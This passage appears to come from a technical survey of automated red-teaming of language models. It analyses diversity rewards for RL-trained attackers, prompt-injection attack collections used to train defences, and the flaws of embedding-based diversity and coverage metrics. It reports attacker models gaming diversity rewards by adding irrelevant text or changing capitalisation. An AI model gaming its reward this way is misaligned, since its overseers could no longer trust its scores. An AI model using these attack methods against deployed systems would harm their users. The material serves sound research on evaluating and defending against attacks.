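An obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty to the usual reward for success. In simplified notation, an attack x that gets the reply y earns

R(y) + λ₁ B_words(x) + λ₂ B_meaning(x) − λ₃ log π(x) − β × KL

- R(y) is the judge's score for the reply.
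- B_words(x) is minus the Self-BLEU of x against earlier attacks, so shared wording lowers the reward.
- B_meaning(x) is minus the average cosine similarity between x and earlier attacks.
- −log π(x) is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write, which discourages it from becoming too predictable.
- The KL term is the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ determine how much novelty counts relative to success, and they can be hard to set. The reward in the invented example below has only two terms. It is the success rate minus λ times the similarity to earlier attacks.

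| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Reward at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar strategy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| New strategy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The familiar strategy gets the highest reward when λ is below 1, so the attacker repeats itself. Nonsense gets the highest reward when λ is above 1.5. The new strategy is best only when λ is between 1 and 1.5, and this range would shift during training as the success rates and the collection of earlier attacks changed.

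Researchers have run into similar problems in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a bonus for unpredictable wording. Its wording stayed moderately varied when the bonus had a maximum weight of 0.1, but its output became incoherent at 0.15. Wen and colleagues added a small reward for correctly formatted attacks, and their attacker learned to produce the format instead of attacks that worked.

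*DiveR-CT* (2024) treats success as a constraint. The attacker maximises novelty as long as its average success score stays above a target c:

maximise the average of B(x), subject to: average of R(y) ≥ c

During training, the weight on success rises when the attacker's success rate is below the target and drops when it is above. The attacker gains nothing from exceeding the target, so it can try strategies that fail more often than the one it uses most.

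*DiveR-CT* also changes the reward for novel meaning. Instead of comparing an attack with the whole history, it uses only the k most similar earlier attacks:

B_near(x) = −(1/k) × Σ cos(x, x′), summed over the k earlier attacks x′ most similar to x

The difference matters when the history is long. Suppose it contains 1,000 attacks, with 100 copies each of ten unrelated attacks. Another copy of one of these has an average similarity of 0.1 to the whole history, while a completely new attack has 0, so the attacker gains little by being original. If the average covers only the 10 most similar past attacks (k = 10), the copy's similarity rises to 1 while the new attack's stays at 0.

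A third approach rewards the attacker for differing from its own previous attempts at the same goal. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker this way to write a series of attacks, and its attacks became more diverse over the series. Attackers without this training didn't benefit from writing a series, even though their prompts asked for diversity.

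### Earning a diversity reward without new strategies

All these rewards compare texts, so an attacker can earn them by changing the text without changing its strategy. Wen and colleagues tested four diversity rewards, some based on wording and some on meaning. The rewards raised measured diversity, but often because the attacker changed capitalization or put irrelevant text in front of the attack.

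Simple arithmetic shows why irrelevant text works so well. Suppose the embedding of a text is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. Two copies of an attack start with different irrelevant passages, which are unrelated to the attack and to each other. If each passage has w times as much influence on the embedding as the attack itself, the similarity of the two texts is

1 / (1 + w²)

Without the passages, w is 0 and so is the cosine distance between the copies. The distance is 0.5 if the passage and the attack have equal influence, and 0.8 if the passage has twice as much. Real embedding models don't add up parts this neatly, but an attacker doesn't need information about how they work. If it happens to make a change that raises the reward, training will reinforce that change.

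Changing letter case can distort Self-BLEU scores even more easily, because the program treats "train" and "TRAIN" as different words unless it first converts all text to lowercase.

Rewarding unpredictability has similar limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers that differed only in how they controlled entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. One did not control it, one used the bonus described above, and one used OPEFO, which balances updates that raise entropy against updates that lower it.

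| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The entropy bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found more settings, such as a documentary, a screenplay and a training course. But they concluded that the attacker was still using essentially the same strategy, because every attack placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

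That conclusion depends on how broadly one defines a strategy. In Tava's scheme of seven families, a screenplay would count as hypothetical framing, while a consultant's briefing might count as contextual manipulation or a claim of authority. So the entropy bonus could have added one or two families in Tava's scheme and none in Bullwinkel's.

Some bonuses also fade when they are most needed. PISmith, another GRPO attacker for prompt injection, reduces its entropy bonus once the average reward passes a threshold. He and colleagues point out that this weakens the pressure to explore as soon as the attacker has found a strategy that works.

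These results show that a diversity score is weak evidence of different strategies when it was also used as the reward. Among attacks that people wrote without thinking about embeddings, a large distance may often indicate a different strategy. But training on the score rewards anything that increases the distance, and adding irrelevant text is usually easier than inventing a strategy. After training, a large distance may therefore no longer indicate a different strategy.

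Using a different score for the final evaluation helps only if the two scores have different weaknesses. Irrelevant text will probably raise the distance under most embedding models, and it also lowers Self-BLEU. In the comparison above, the attacker's reward was based on entropy, and both Self-BLEU and embedding distance still improved even though Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no new strategy.

He and colleagues reward new strategies more directly. Their attacker, PIPETTE-Red, gets extra reward when an attack succeeds and a language model judges that the strategies found so far do not explain it. Rewording alone should therefore earn little, but the attacker might still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. He and colleagues have not compared the judge's ratings with human labels. Their test of whether the attacks produce a better defence is more convincing, because PIPETTE-Red was not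 rewarded for improving the defence.

### Do repetitive attacks make worse training data?

Developers often train a model on the attacks a red team has found. If the attacks all use the same strategy, the model may learn to resist that strategy and little else. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this happened to their defender. Training it together with the attacker reduced the ASR on one set of test prompts, WildGuardTest, from 23.7% to 1.7%. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style, the ASR fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. A rival training method reached 10.3% on DAN, so a stronger defense was possible. But the two methods differ in many ways, and the narrowness of the attacks is only one possible explanation for the gap.

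He and colleagues compared collections of attacks more directly. RL-Hammer and PISmith each attacked an AI agent on 560 tasks, and the team kept every successful injection. They then trained the agent to resist these injections, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour. They tested the trained agents with three new attack methods. The worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is the highest of the three rates at which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. They later repeated the procedure with PIPETTE-Red.

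| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst-case ASR after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: successful attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
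| Worst-case ASR after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collections were larger than RL-Hammer's for both models, but they led to a weaker defence in every setting except fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest and gave the strongest defence in all four settings, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

He and colleagues hypothesize that PISmith applied the same few strategies to more tasks, which added attacks without adding much for the agent to learn. They say they have not established this as the only cause. In support, they estimate how well the strategies in each collection explain a set of unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer and PISmith, the estimate stopped improving early in training.

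PISmith's collection was larger because it broke more tasks. On Qwen3-4B, it broke 385 of the 560 tasks at least once, while RL-Hammer broke 187. PISmith averaged about 19 successful attacks per broken task, fewer than RL-Hammer's 23. If repetition explains the weaker defence, the attacks must repeat across tasks, which counting attacks per task would not reveal.

Chance could explain much of the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer. The test used only 40 tasks, so each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points of ASR. The 20-point gap is a difference of 19 tasks against 11, and the gaps in the other three settings are only one or two tasks. If the two agents' results were independent, even the largest gap would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test might give a clearer answer, but it would need per-task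 results.

He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which simple, pre-written attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B, and preferred those where the agent also completed the user's task. This makes sense for a stress test, because the more powerful attack methods need around 250 attempts per task. But because the tasks weren't a random sample, the percentages don't estimate how often the agents would fail on ordinary tasks.

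The training method also mattered. The same two Qwen3-4B collections produced a 20-point gap after reinforcement learning and a 2.5-point gap in the other direction after fine-tuning. A lack of variety in PISmith's attacks can't fully explain the reversal, since the attacks were the same both times. Perhaps reinforcement learning is more sensitive to repetition, or one of the training runs went badly.

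The size of a collection may also have made little difference to the agent's training. He and colleagues' full method trains for 200 steps with 12 tasks per step, and a quarter of the tasks contain no attack, so the agent is trained on at most 1,800 attacks. If the reinforcement learning in this comparison followed the same schedule, it left out most of either Qwen3-4B collection. The result would then depend on how useful a typical attack was, and PISmith's attacks could have been less useful for reasons other than repetition. For instance, they might have been easier to resist or less similar to the three attack methods in the test.

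PIPETTE-Red's advantage could also come from training on a wider range of tasks. At each training step, it wrote 6 attacks on each of 12 tasks, whereas RL-Hammer wrote 32 attacks on each of 4 tasks and PISmith wrote 16 on each of 4. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red therefore had three times as many opportunities to visit each task. This may have made its attacks better training data, even if the reward for new strategies contributed nothing.

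A cleaner experiment would take all its attacks from one attacker and build training sets of equal size that cover the same tasks but use different numbers of strategies. If, over several training runs, agents trained on more strategies resisted new attacks better, repetition would be a much more likely cause.

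## Do distances between embeddings track differences between failures?

Embedding distances mostly reflect the texts' topic and wording, and only partly how a system failed. A known failure mode can therefore look new when it is worded differently, and two distinct failure modes can look the same when they share a topic. Both errors can occur even when no attacker is trying to raise its diversity score.

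Suppose tool A finds a single failure mode, the clock error (the assistant answers "25:40"), in questions on ten topics, including trains, hospital shifts and baking. Tool B finds ten different failure modes, all in questions about trains. If the embeddings group the prompts by topic, tool A gets a count of ten and tool B gets a count of one, the reverse of the correct counts.

A better threshold can't always fix this. For example, each embedding might have a topic part and a mechanism part, at right angles to each other, with the topic part t times as long. Two failures with the same topic but different mechanisms would then have a similarity of t²/(1 + t²), while two with the same mechanism but different topics would have a similarity of 1/(1 + t²). If t is 3, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so any threshold low enough to merge the failures that share a mechanism also merges the ones that only share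 a topic. A threshold can separate the two cases correctly only if the mechanism part is longer than the topic part.

### Topic, negation, language and length

A simple embedding counts how often each word occurs in a text. The table shows the cosine similarity of these counts for five pairs of harmless questions. We assume that the assistant gets every question wrong.

| First question | Second question | Similarity | Same failure mode? |
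|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the flight to Oslo? | How much is the flight to Oslo? | 0.86 | No: it ignores time zones in one and leaves out a fee in the other |
| How long is the flight to Oslo? | When should my sister call Tokyo? | 0 | Yes: it ignores time zones |
| Which trains stop in Lyon? | Which trains do not stop in Lyon? | 0.85 | No: it invents a train in one and overlooks "not" in the other |
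| When does the train arrive? | Wann kommt der Zug an? | 0 | Yes: it answers "25:40" |
| When does the train arrive? | The same question plus 45 different words about luggage | 0.32 | Yes: it answers "25:40" |

At a threshold of 0.8, word counts give the wrong result for all five pairs, which were chosen to show this. A trained embedding model should do better on some of them. For instance, a model trained on several languages should place the German question close to the English one. But the two questions about Lyon may still be close together, because they share a topic and most of their words.

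Ignoring language can also be a mistake. In German, "halb drei" means half past two. If an assistant reads it as half past three, that is a failure the English translation would not trigger, so an embedding model that places translations close together could hide it.

There is some evidence that spelling affects trained embeddings even when the meaning stays the same. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examines 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Cosine similarity was 0.056 higher if both uses had the same word form. It was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency, or about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common. These figures are for single words, and the effects may be smaller in embeddings of whole texts.

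### How much of the attackers' lost variety was due to length?

The three attackers that Tava trained lost 37% to 39% of their variety, measured by the distance between attacks on the same request. Their attacks also became longer. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* includes an exploratory analysis of how much of the lost variety might be explained by the added length.

Longer attacks were closer together even before the attackers were trained. The mean distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. The reason isn't clear, but longer attacks on the same request may contain more of the same stock phrases. Length could have the opposite effect if an attacker put a different irrelevant passage in front of each attack, which increases the distance between attacks.

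To adjust for length, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by average length: under 184 characters, 184 to 243, and 244 or more. It then compared trained and untrained attackers within each band and averaged the results, weighting the bands by the untrained attacker's mix of lengths. A band counted only if both attackers had at least 15 pairs in it.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
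| Average length after training, relative to before | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Diversity retained | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diversity retained, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 95% interval after matching | 0.61–0.84 | 0.54–0.751 | 0.65–0.80 |

Matching for length removes about a fifth of the loss. All three intervals remain below 1, so the attackers still appear to have lost some variety. But all three also extend above 0.75, the limit Tava had set for reporting a reduction, so none of the runs would have met that criterion with the matched figures. Run 2 would have missed it by only 0.001.

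Run 2 is the best evidence that length wasn't the main cause. Its attacks got only 16% longer, yet it lost as much variety as the other two runs. But in run 3, length could explain nearly the whole loss two-thirds of the way through training, when the attacker had retained 0.79 of its variety without matching for length and 0.99 with it.

The adjustment may also be too small. In runs 1 and 3, nearly all pairs from the trained attacker were in the longest band by the end, so the comparison uses only that band, which has no upper limit. The trained attacks in it were probably longer than the untrained ones.

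The attackers' favourite strategy doesn't seem to need more words than the others. If it did, matching could remove too much. Late in training, successful attacks with hypothetical framing averaged 383 characters, compared with 370 for requests for another format and 397 for the remaining families.

The finding that still holds is a drop of roughly 30% in embedding distance, with a wide margin of error. Nobody labelled the strategies by hand, so the number of strategies the attackers lost is still unknown.

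### Do diversity scores agree with people?

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) found that people were much better than automatic scores at recognising varied content. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies to the same prompt, some with varied content and others with much the same content. The workers varied their wording in both kinds of set. For a prompt about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, the repetitive set included "Not much." and "It was pretty dull.", which share no words but mean nearly the same thing.

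A good diversity score should be higher for sets with varied content. Tevet and Berant tested scores based on word sequences and on neural language models, including one that used Sentence-BERT embeddings. This last score ranks sets in the same order as mean pairwise distance, so the test also covers the score that Li and colleagues calculated from Sentence-BERT embeddings of their red-teaming prompts.

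The word-based scores did poorly. The neural scores did better, but people who rated each set from 1 to 5 did substantially better than any of the scores.

In another test, Tevet and Berant had a language model write the replies and varied settings such as its temperature, which controls how predictable its word choices are. Word-based scores followed these changes closely. Tevet and Berant concluded that such settings mainly affect the form of the text, not its content. A red team that raises its attacker's temperature could therefore get a better diversity score without finding new kinds of failure.

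Some of the disagreement between human judgements and diversity scores may come from averaging over pairs. Tevet and Berant recommend asking people to rate the diversity of a whole set instead of asking about each pair and averaging the answers. If averaging makes even human judgements less useful, a better embedding model won't remove all of the disagreement.

Human ratings also have limits. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets when the replies were of poor quality. They struggled with sets of more than ten replies, so a red team can't ask someone to rate the diversity of 1,000 failures.

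The neural scores in this test are old, and newer ones may be closer to human judgement. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions later scores based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another. In principle, these scores could detect the "not" in the question about Lyon.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested two measures of word overlap and one based on embeddings, and all three still diverged from human judgement. Su and colleagues' 2026 benchmark included newer embedding models, but compared the scores with known topics instead of human ratings. None of these tests used failures of AI systems. Even a score that matched people's ratings of content could reflect differences in the topics of failures rather than in their causes.

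### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that, for a type of recommender system, two models can make identical predictions but give completely different cosine similarities. The system gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the matching numbers in their vectors and adding the products. If we triple the first number in every item's vector and divide the first number in every user's vector by three, the predictions stay the same, but the angles between the item vectors change, and so do their cosine similarities.

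| Version | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predictions | Cosine similarity of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First number of each item tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second number of each item tripled | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

Whether training leaves this choice open depends on its objective. Let X be the data, A and B the matrices the model learns (the rows of B are the item vectors), and λ the weight of a penalty on large values. Steck and colleagues compare two objectives:

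1. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective depends only on the product ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) is the same product, so training does not determine D, even though the similarities depend on it. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the similarity between any two different items 0. The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which fixes the scale and makes the similarities unique. Steck and colleagues do not settle whether these unique values are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

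The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but they don't test any. One remedy they propose is to train the model on cosine similarity.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that many text embedding models already keep every vector at length 1 during training. Stretching one dimension would normally break that constraint, so the relative scale of the dimensions is no longer arbitrary. Bouhsine gives the example of sentence-transformers, the family of models that includes all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already distorted their directions.

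Bouhsine's proof has a gap, though it probably doesn't matter in practice. If the two original items are scaled to length 1, multiplying their first numbers by √1.8 and their second numbers by √0.2 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their similarity from 0 to 0.8. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, since its length would change to about 1.34. With thousands of texts pointing in many directions, a rescaling that changes similarities is very unlikely to keep every length at 1.

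The objection by Steck and colleagues is a good reason to check how an embedding model was trained, but it doesn't invalidate the distances in red-teaming papers. Bouhsine's answer shows only that the similarities aren't arbitrary; they can be stable and meaningful but still reflect topic far more than the cause of a failure.

A model's embeddings may also be anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow range of directions. Two unrelated texts might then have a cosine similarity of 0.7, so a similarity of 0.8 would be weak evidence that two failures are the same. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular model.

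### Training a model to recognise equivalent texts

One can train a classifier to decide whether two texts differ in a way that matters, instead of measuring the distance between them. Zhang and colleagues did this to count how many distinct answers a language model gives to the same prompt. They treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent.

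The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this definition, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier matched the human labels on 79% of the test pairs. With only 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points.

The method counts distinct answers much as greedy filtering does, but it compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group and uses the classifier instead of the threshold. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers out of ten.

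A red team could label pairs by the repair test instead, which would group the train and nurse questions despite their different topics. But it would need to label its own pairs, because a classifier trained on stories and recommendations has not learned what causes failures.

Classifier errors also distort the count more in larger collections. Suppose all the failures are distinct, but the classifier wrongly says "equivalent" in 10% of comparisons, independently each time. With m groups so far, a new failure has a 0.9ᵐ chance of starting its own group. On average, ten failures would produce about 7 groups, and 1,000 would produce only about 45. Even a 1% error rate would reduce 1,000 failures to about 240 groups. Real errors wouldn't be independent, and most pairs may be easy to tell apart, but a classifier that works for ten answers could still be useless for counting thousands of failures.

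### Comparing explanations of attacks

He and colleagues compare explanations of how attacks work instead of the attacks themselves. Their method, part of PIPETTE, looks for strategies that recur across many prompt injections and then measures how well those strategies explain a new injection. It removes task-specific details before comparing anything and allows an attack to combine several strategies.

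He et al. adapted the method from earlier work on jailbreaks. They credit *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper by Dabas, Huynh and others, with breaking attacks down into recurring strategies and with the score for explaining new ones. They applied the method to prompt injection and used the score to reward an attacker during training.

The first stage builds a dictionary of strategies:

1. A language model, the extractor, reads each successful attack and writes one or more explanations of how it redirects the agent, leaving out the specific task.
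2. An embedding model turns every explanation into a vector of length 1. These vectors are the columns of a matrix X.
3. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a small number of shared components that can be combined to approximate all the explanations.
4. For each component, the method finds the explanations that best reconstruct it, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. It then merges components with very similar descriptions.

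Step 3 solves

minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ), where no column of D is longer than 1

The columns of the dictionary D are its 32 components, and Γ contains the amount of each component in each explanation. The first term penalises poor approximations. The second favours using only a few components per explanation, and α controls how strongly.

Suppose the dictionary contains the components (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new explanation has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity to the closer component is 0.8, so it would count as new under a threshold of 0.9. But the vector is exactly 0.8 times the first component plus 0.6 times the second, so the attack only combines two known strategies.

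For a new explanation x, the method finds the amounts γ that

minimise ½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in γ)

It gives another language model, the grader, the attack and the five components with the largest amounts. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how completely the components explain the attack. The Explainability Score (ES) is this rating, rescaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over the attack's explanations. The closer the score is to 1, the more completely known strategies explain the attack.

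The rating depends on how much of the attack's strategy the dictionary covers and whether it misses a critical part. The grader splits the strategy into parts and gives critical parts a weight of 2 and other parts a weight of 1. If an attack has two critical parts and one other part, and the dictionary covers one critical part and the other part, the coverage is 3/5. That earns a rating of 2, but the grader subtracts a point for the missing critical part, so the score is 0. If the dictionary covers both critical parts but not the other part, the coverage is 4/5, the rating is 3 and the score is 0.5.

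### What does the Explainability Score measure?

He et al. used the score to test whether attackers kept finding useful strategies during training. Every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate attack method. If an attacker was still discovering strategies that ChatInject also uses, the score should have kept rising.

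| Attacker | ES against Qwen3-4B | ES against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, plateau | about 0.20 | about 0.35 |
| PIPETTE-Red, later in training | about 0.60 | about 0.77 |

RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, while PISmith's stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two dictionaries. This supports the claim that both attackers kept applying a few strategies to more tasks. Counting their successful attacks would have suggested steady progress.

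However, a score that falls as the collection grows can't measure only the strategies in it, because the earlier attacks are still there. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the dictionary. Suppose 10 of 7,000 explanations describe a rare strategy. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds at most ½ to the error for each of them, or at most 5 in total. If using its component for a wording variant of a common strategy instead reduces the error by 0.001 for each of the other 6,990 explanations, that removes about 7. If we ignore the α term, dropping the rare strategy then lowers the total error.

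Repeats can therefore lower the score even though the method is meant to discount them. A low score may mean that an attacker never found a strategy, or that it found the strategy a few times among many repeats. The second case may still matter for training a defence, but reporting the strategy as missing would be wrong.

The test also uses only one attack method. An attacker could discover many strategies that ChatInject doesn't use and still get a low score. The score is better described as coverage of ChatInject than as a general measure of variety, and it doesn't count strategies.

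Models make all the judgements. The extractor, Qwen3-1.7B, is small, and the dictionary omits any strategy it misses. Vague explanations from the extractor, such as "distracts the agent", could seem to explain almost any attack and so raise the score. The instructions for naming components warn against overly broad names, but nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human labels.

PIPETTE-Red's lead needs particular caution because its training used the same score. Each successful attack earned a reward proportional to 1 − ES, measured against a dictionary of PIPETTE-Red's own earlier strategies. Collecting this reward couldn't by itself improve the test result, because the reward was higher for attacks that the dictionary explained badly, whereas the test result is higher when the dictionary explains ChatInject well. Vague explanations would have reduced the reward, because they make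 later attacks look familiar.

Still, PIPETTE-Red learned in training to find differences that this extractor and grader recognise. If the same models score the test attacks, whatever they miss affects both the attacker and its evaluation. RL-Hammer and PISmith could not adapt to these models during training. A fairer comparison would use different models for the test and ask people to label the strategies in a sample of attacks from all three attackers.

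## What does a coverage figure say about the failures found and those still missing?

Full coverage requires only one failure per category, so a tool can soon cover a short list of categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorts failures into six threat categories, such as data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use. It compares five ways of finding vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, each with the same number of queries. The last column of the table gives the expected number of categories reached if n vulnerabilities fell into the six at random, which is 6 × (1 − (5/6)ⁿ).

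| Method | Vulnerabilities | Categories reached | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Templates | 18 | 6 | 5.8 |
| AdvPrompter, an older automated tool | 23 | 6 | 5.9 |
| The paper's own tool | 47 | 6 | 6.0 |

The number of categories reached is almost exactly what one would expect from the number of vulnerabilities found, so coverage adds very little information beyond that number. Three methods have full coverage, although one of them found more than twice as many vulnerabilities as either of the others.

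The paper's formula explains why full coverage is so easy to reach:

coverage = (1/k) × the number of categories j in which the highest score V_j exceeds the threshold τ_j

Here k is 6, and V_j is a detector's score for how badly a response fails in category j. Only the highest score in each category counts, so further failures in a category add nothing unless they score higher. Every response is scored in all six categories, so a single very bad response could in principle cover all six.

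Low coverage is more informative. The full tool had to cover at least 80% of the six categories, which means at least five. Without that requirement, it found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories. Its diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, so a developer who saw just the count and that score would have had no reason to suspect that the tool had missed four categories.

### Grids of risk category and attack style

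A grid has more cells than a list and takes longer to fill. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a 10 × 10 grid with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell holds one prompt. Their method is based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best solution in every cell of a grid, and it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for.
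2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and attack style. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. Keep the prompt with the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked. This attack success rate is also a coverage figure, because it is the share of cells with a working attack.

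That figure doesn't show how many weaknesses the model has. Each cell keeps only one prompt, whether the tool found one weakness there or fifty. One weakness can also fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method partly because a prompt that works for one risk category often works for another after small changes. This makes the search efficient, but a single trick could fill all ten cells for its attack style. The wording filter in step 2 doesn't prevent this, because it compares a new prompt only with the prompt it came from.

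The same 50 failures can give very different coverage figures depending on the number of cells in the grid. If they fall at random into K equally likely cells, the expected coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/K)⁵⁰. That is practically 100% for a list of six categories, about 39% for a grid of 100 cells and about 5% for one of 1,000.

A finer grid still misses failures outside its categories. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests models that score the steps of a mathematical argument, and sorts the edits that fool them by kind and size in a 5 × 5 grid. The paper acknowledges that two edits in the same cell can differ substantially in meaning, and that entirely new kinds of edit may lie outside the grid. Its coverage figure therefore applies only to the kinds of edit the researchers thought of.

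### Filled cells without a failure

Some studies count a cell as covered even if the attack in it failed. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained several attacker models to fill a grid of 154 cells, made up of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. They define coverage as the share of cells that contain a prompt, with no minimum harmfulness for the response. Their second measure, the QD-Score, adds up the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in every cell. Each score is the probability that a safety classifier assigns to "unsafe". Dividing the QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives the average score.

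| Prompts tested on Gemma-2-9B | Coverage | QD-Score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark prompts | 12% | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| GFlowNets, an older training method | 75% | 77.0 | 0.67 |
| The new method, QDRT | 98% | 93.9 | 0.62 |

The benchmark prompts cover 12% of the grid, although the classifier rated most of the responses safe. Similarly, QDRT's 98% coverage doesn't mean that Gemma fails in 98% of the cells. QDRT has a higher total than GFlowNets because it fills more cells, even though its average cell is slightly less harmful. Wang and colleagues also plot the share of prompts above each harmfulness threshold, which is more useful than the coverage figure because readers can choose what counts as a failure.

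Counting only the cells that contain a failure can reverse a ranking of attack methods by coverage. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with PAIR, an older attack method, on GPT-OSS-20B. The published percentages imply a grid of 625 cells.

| Method | Cells filled | Cells with a failure score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 395 (63%) | 73 (12%) |
| MAP-Elites | 227 (36%) | 146 (23%) |

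PAIR covered far more of the grid, but MAP-Elites found failures in twice as many cells. On GPT-5-Mini, no method produced a score above 0.5, so none of the cells they filled counted as failures.

*T-MAP* (2026), which attacks AI agents, distinguishes partial from complete success. One rival method filled its grid mostly with attacks that only partly worked. The paper cautions that even broad coverage "is not a definitive measure of true diversity", and separately measures the diversity of the 64 prompts in its final grid.

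### Cells filled by mistake

A small share of classification errors can fill a large share of a grid, because one misfiled failure is enough to fill a cell. Suppose a tool finds 1,000 failures that all belong in 10 of 100 cells, and a classifier puts 10% of them into the other 90 cells at random. Those 100 errors would fill about 61 of the 90 empty cells, so coverage would be 71% instead of 10%. With 5,000 failures and the same error rate, coverage would be almost 100%. Real classifiers tend to confuse similar categories, so the errors would probably fill fewer cells, but they would still fill more of them the longer the tool runs.

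Samvelyan and colleagues filed each prompt under the cell it was meant for instead of using a classifier, which could be inaccurate. A prompt therefore ends up in the wrong cell if the model that rewrites the prompts ignores the requested style. One of their two evaluators, Llama Guard, counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the intended risk category, but neither evaluator checked the attack style.

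Judgements of whether a response is harmful are also uncertain. On 100 prompt-response pairs, human evaluators agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the model that labels attack styles. They kept the prompts and harmfulness scores but replaced GPT-4.1's style labels with labels from a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. QDRT's QD-Score fell by 2% on Gemma-2-9B, 6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 10% on Qwen2.5-7B. It fell because more prompts now shared a cell, and only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell counts.

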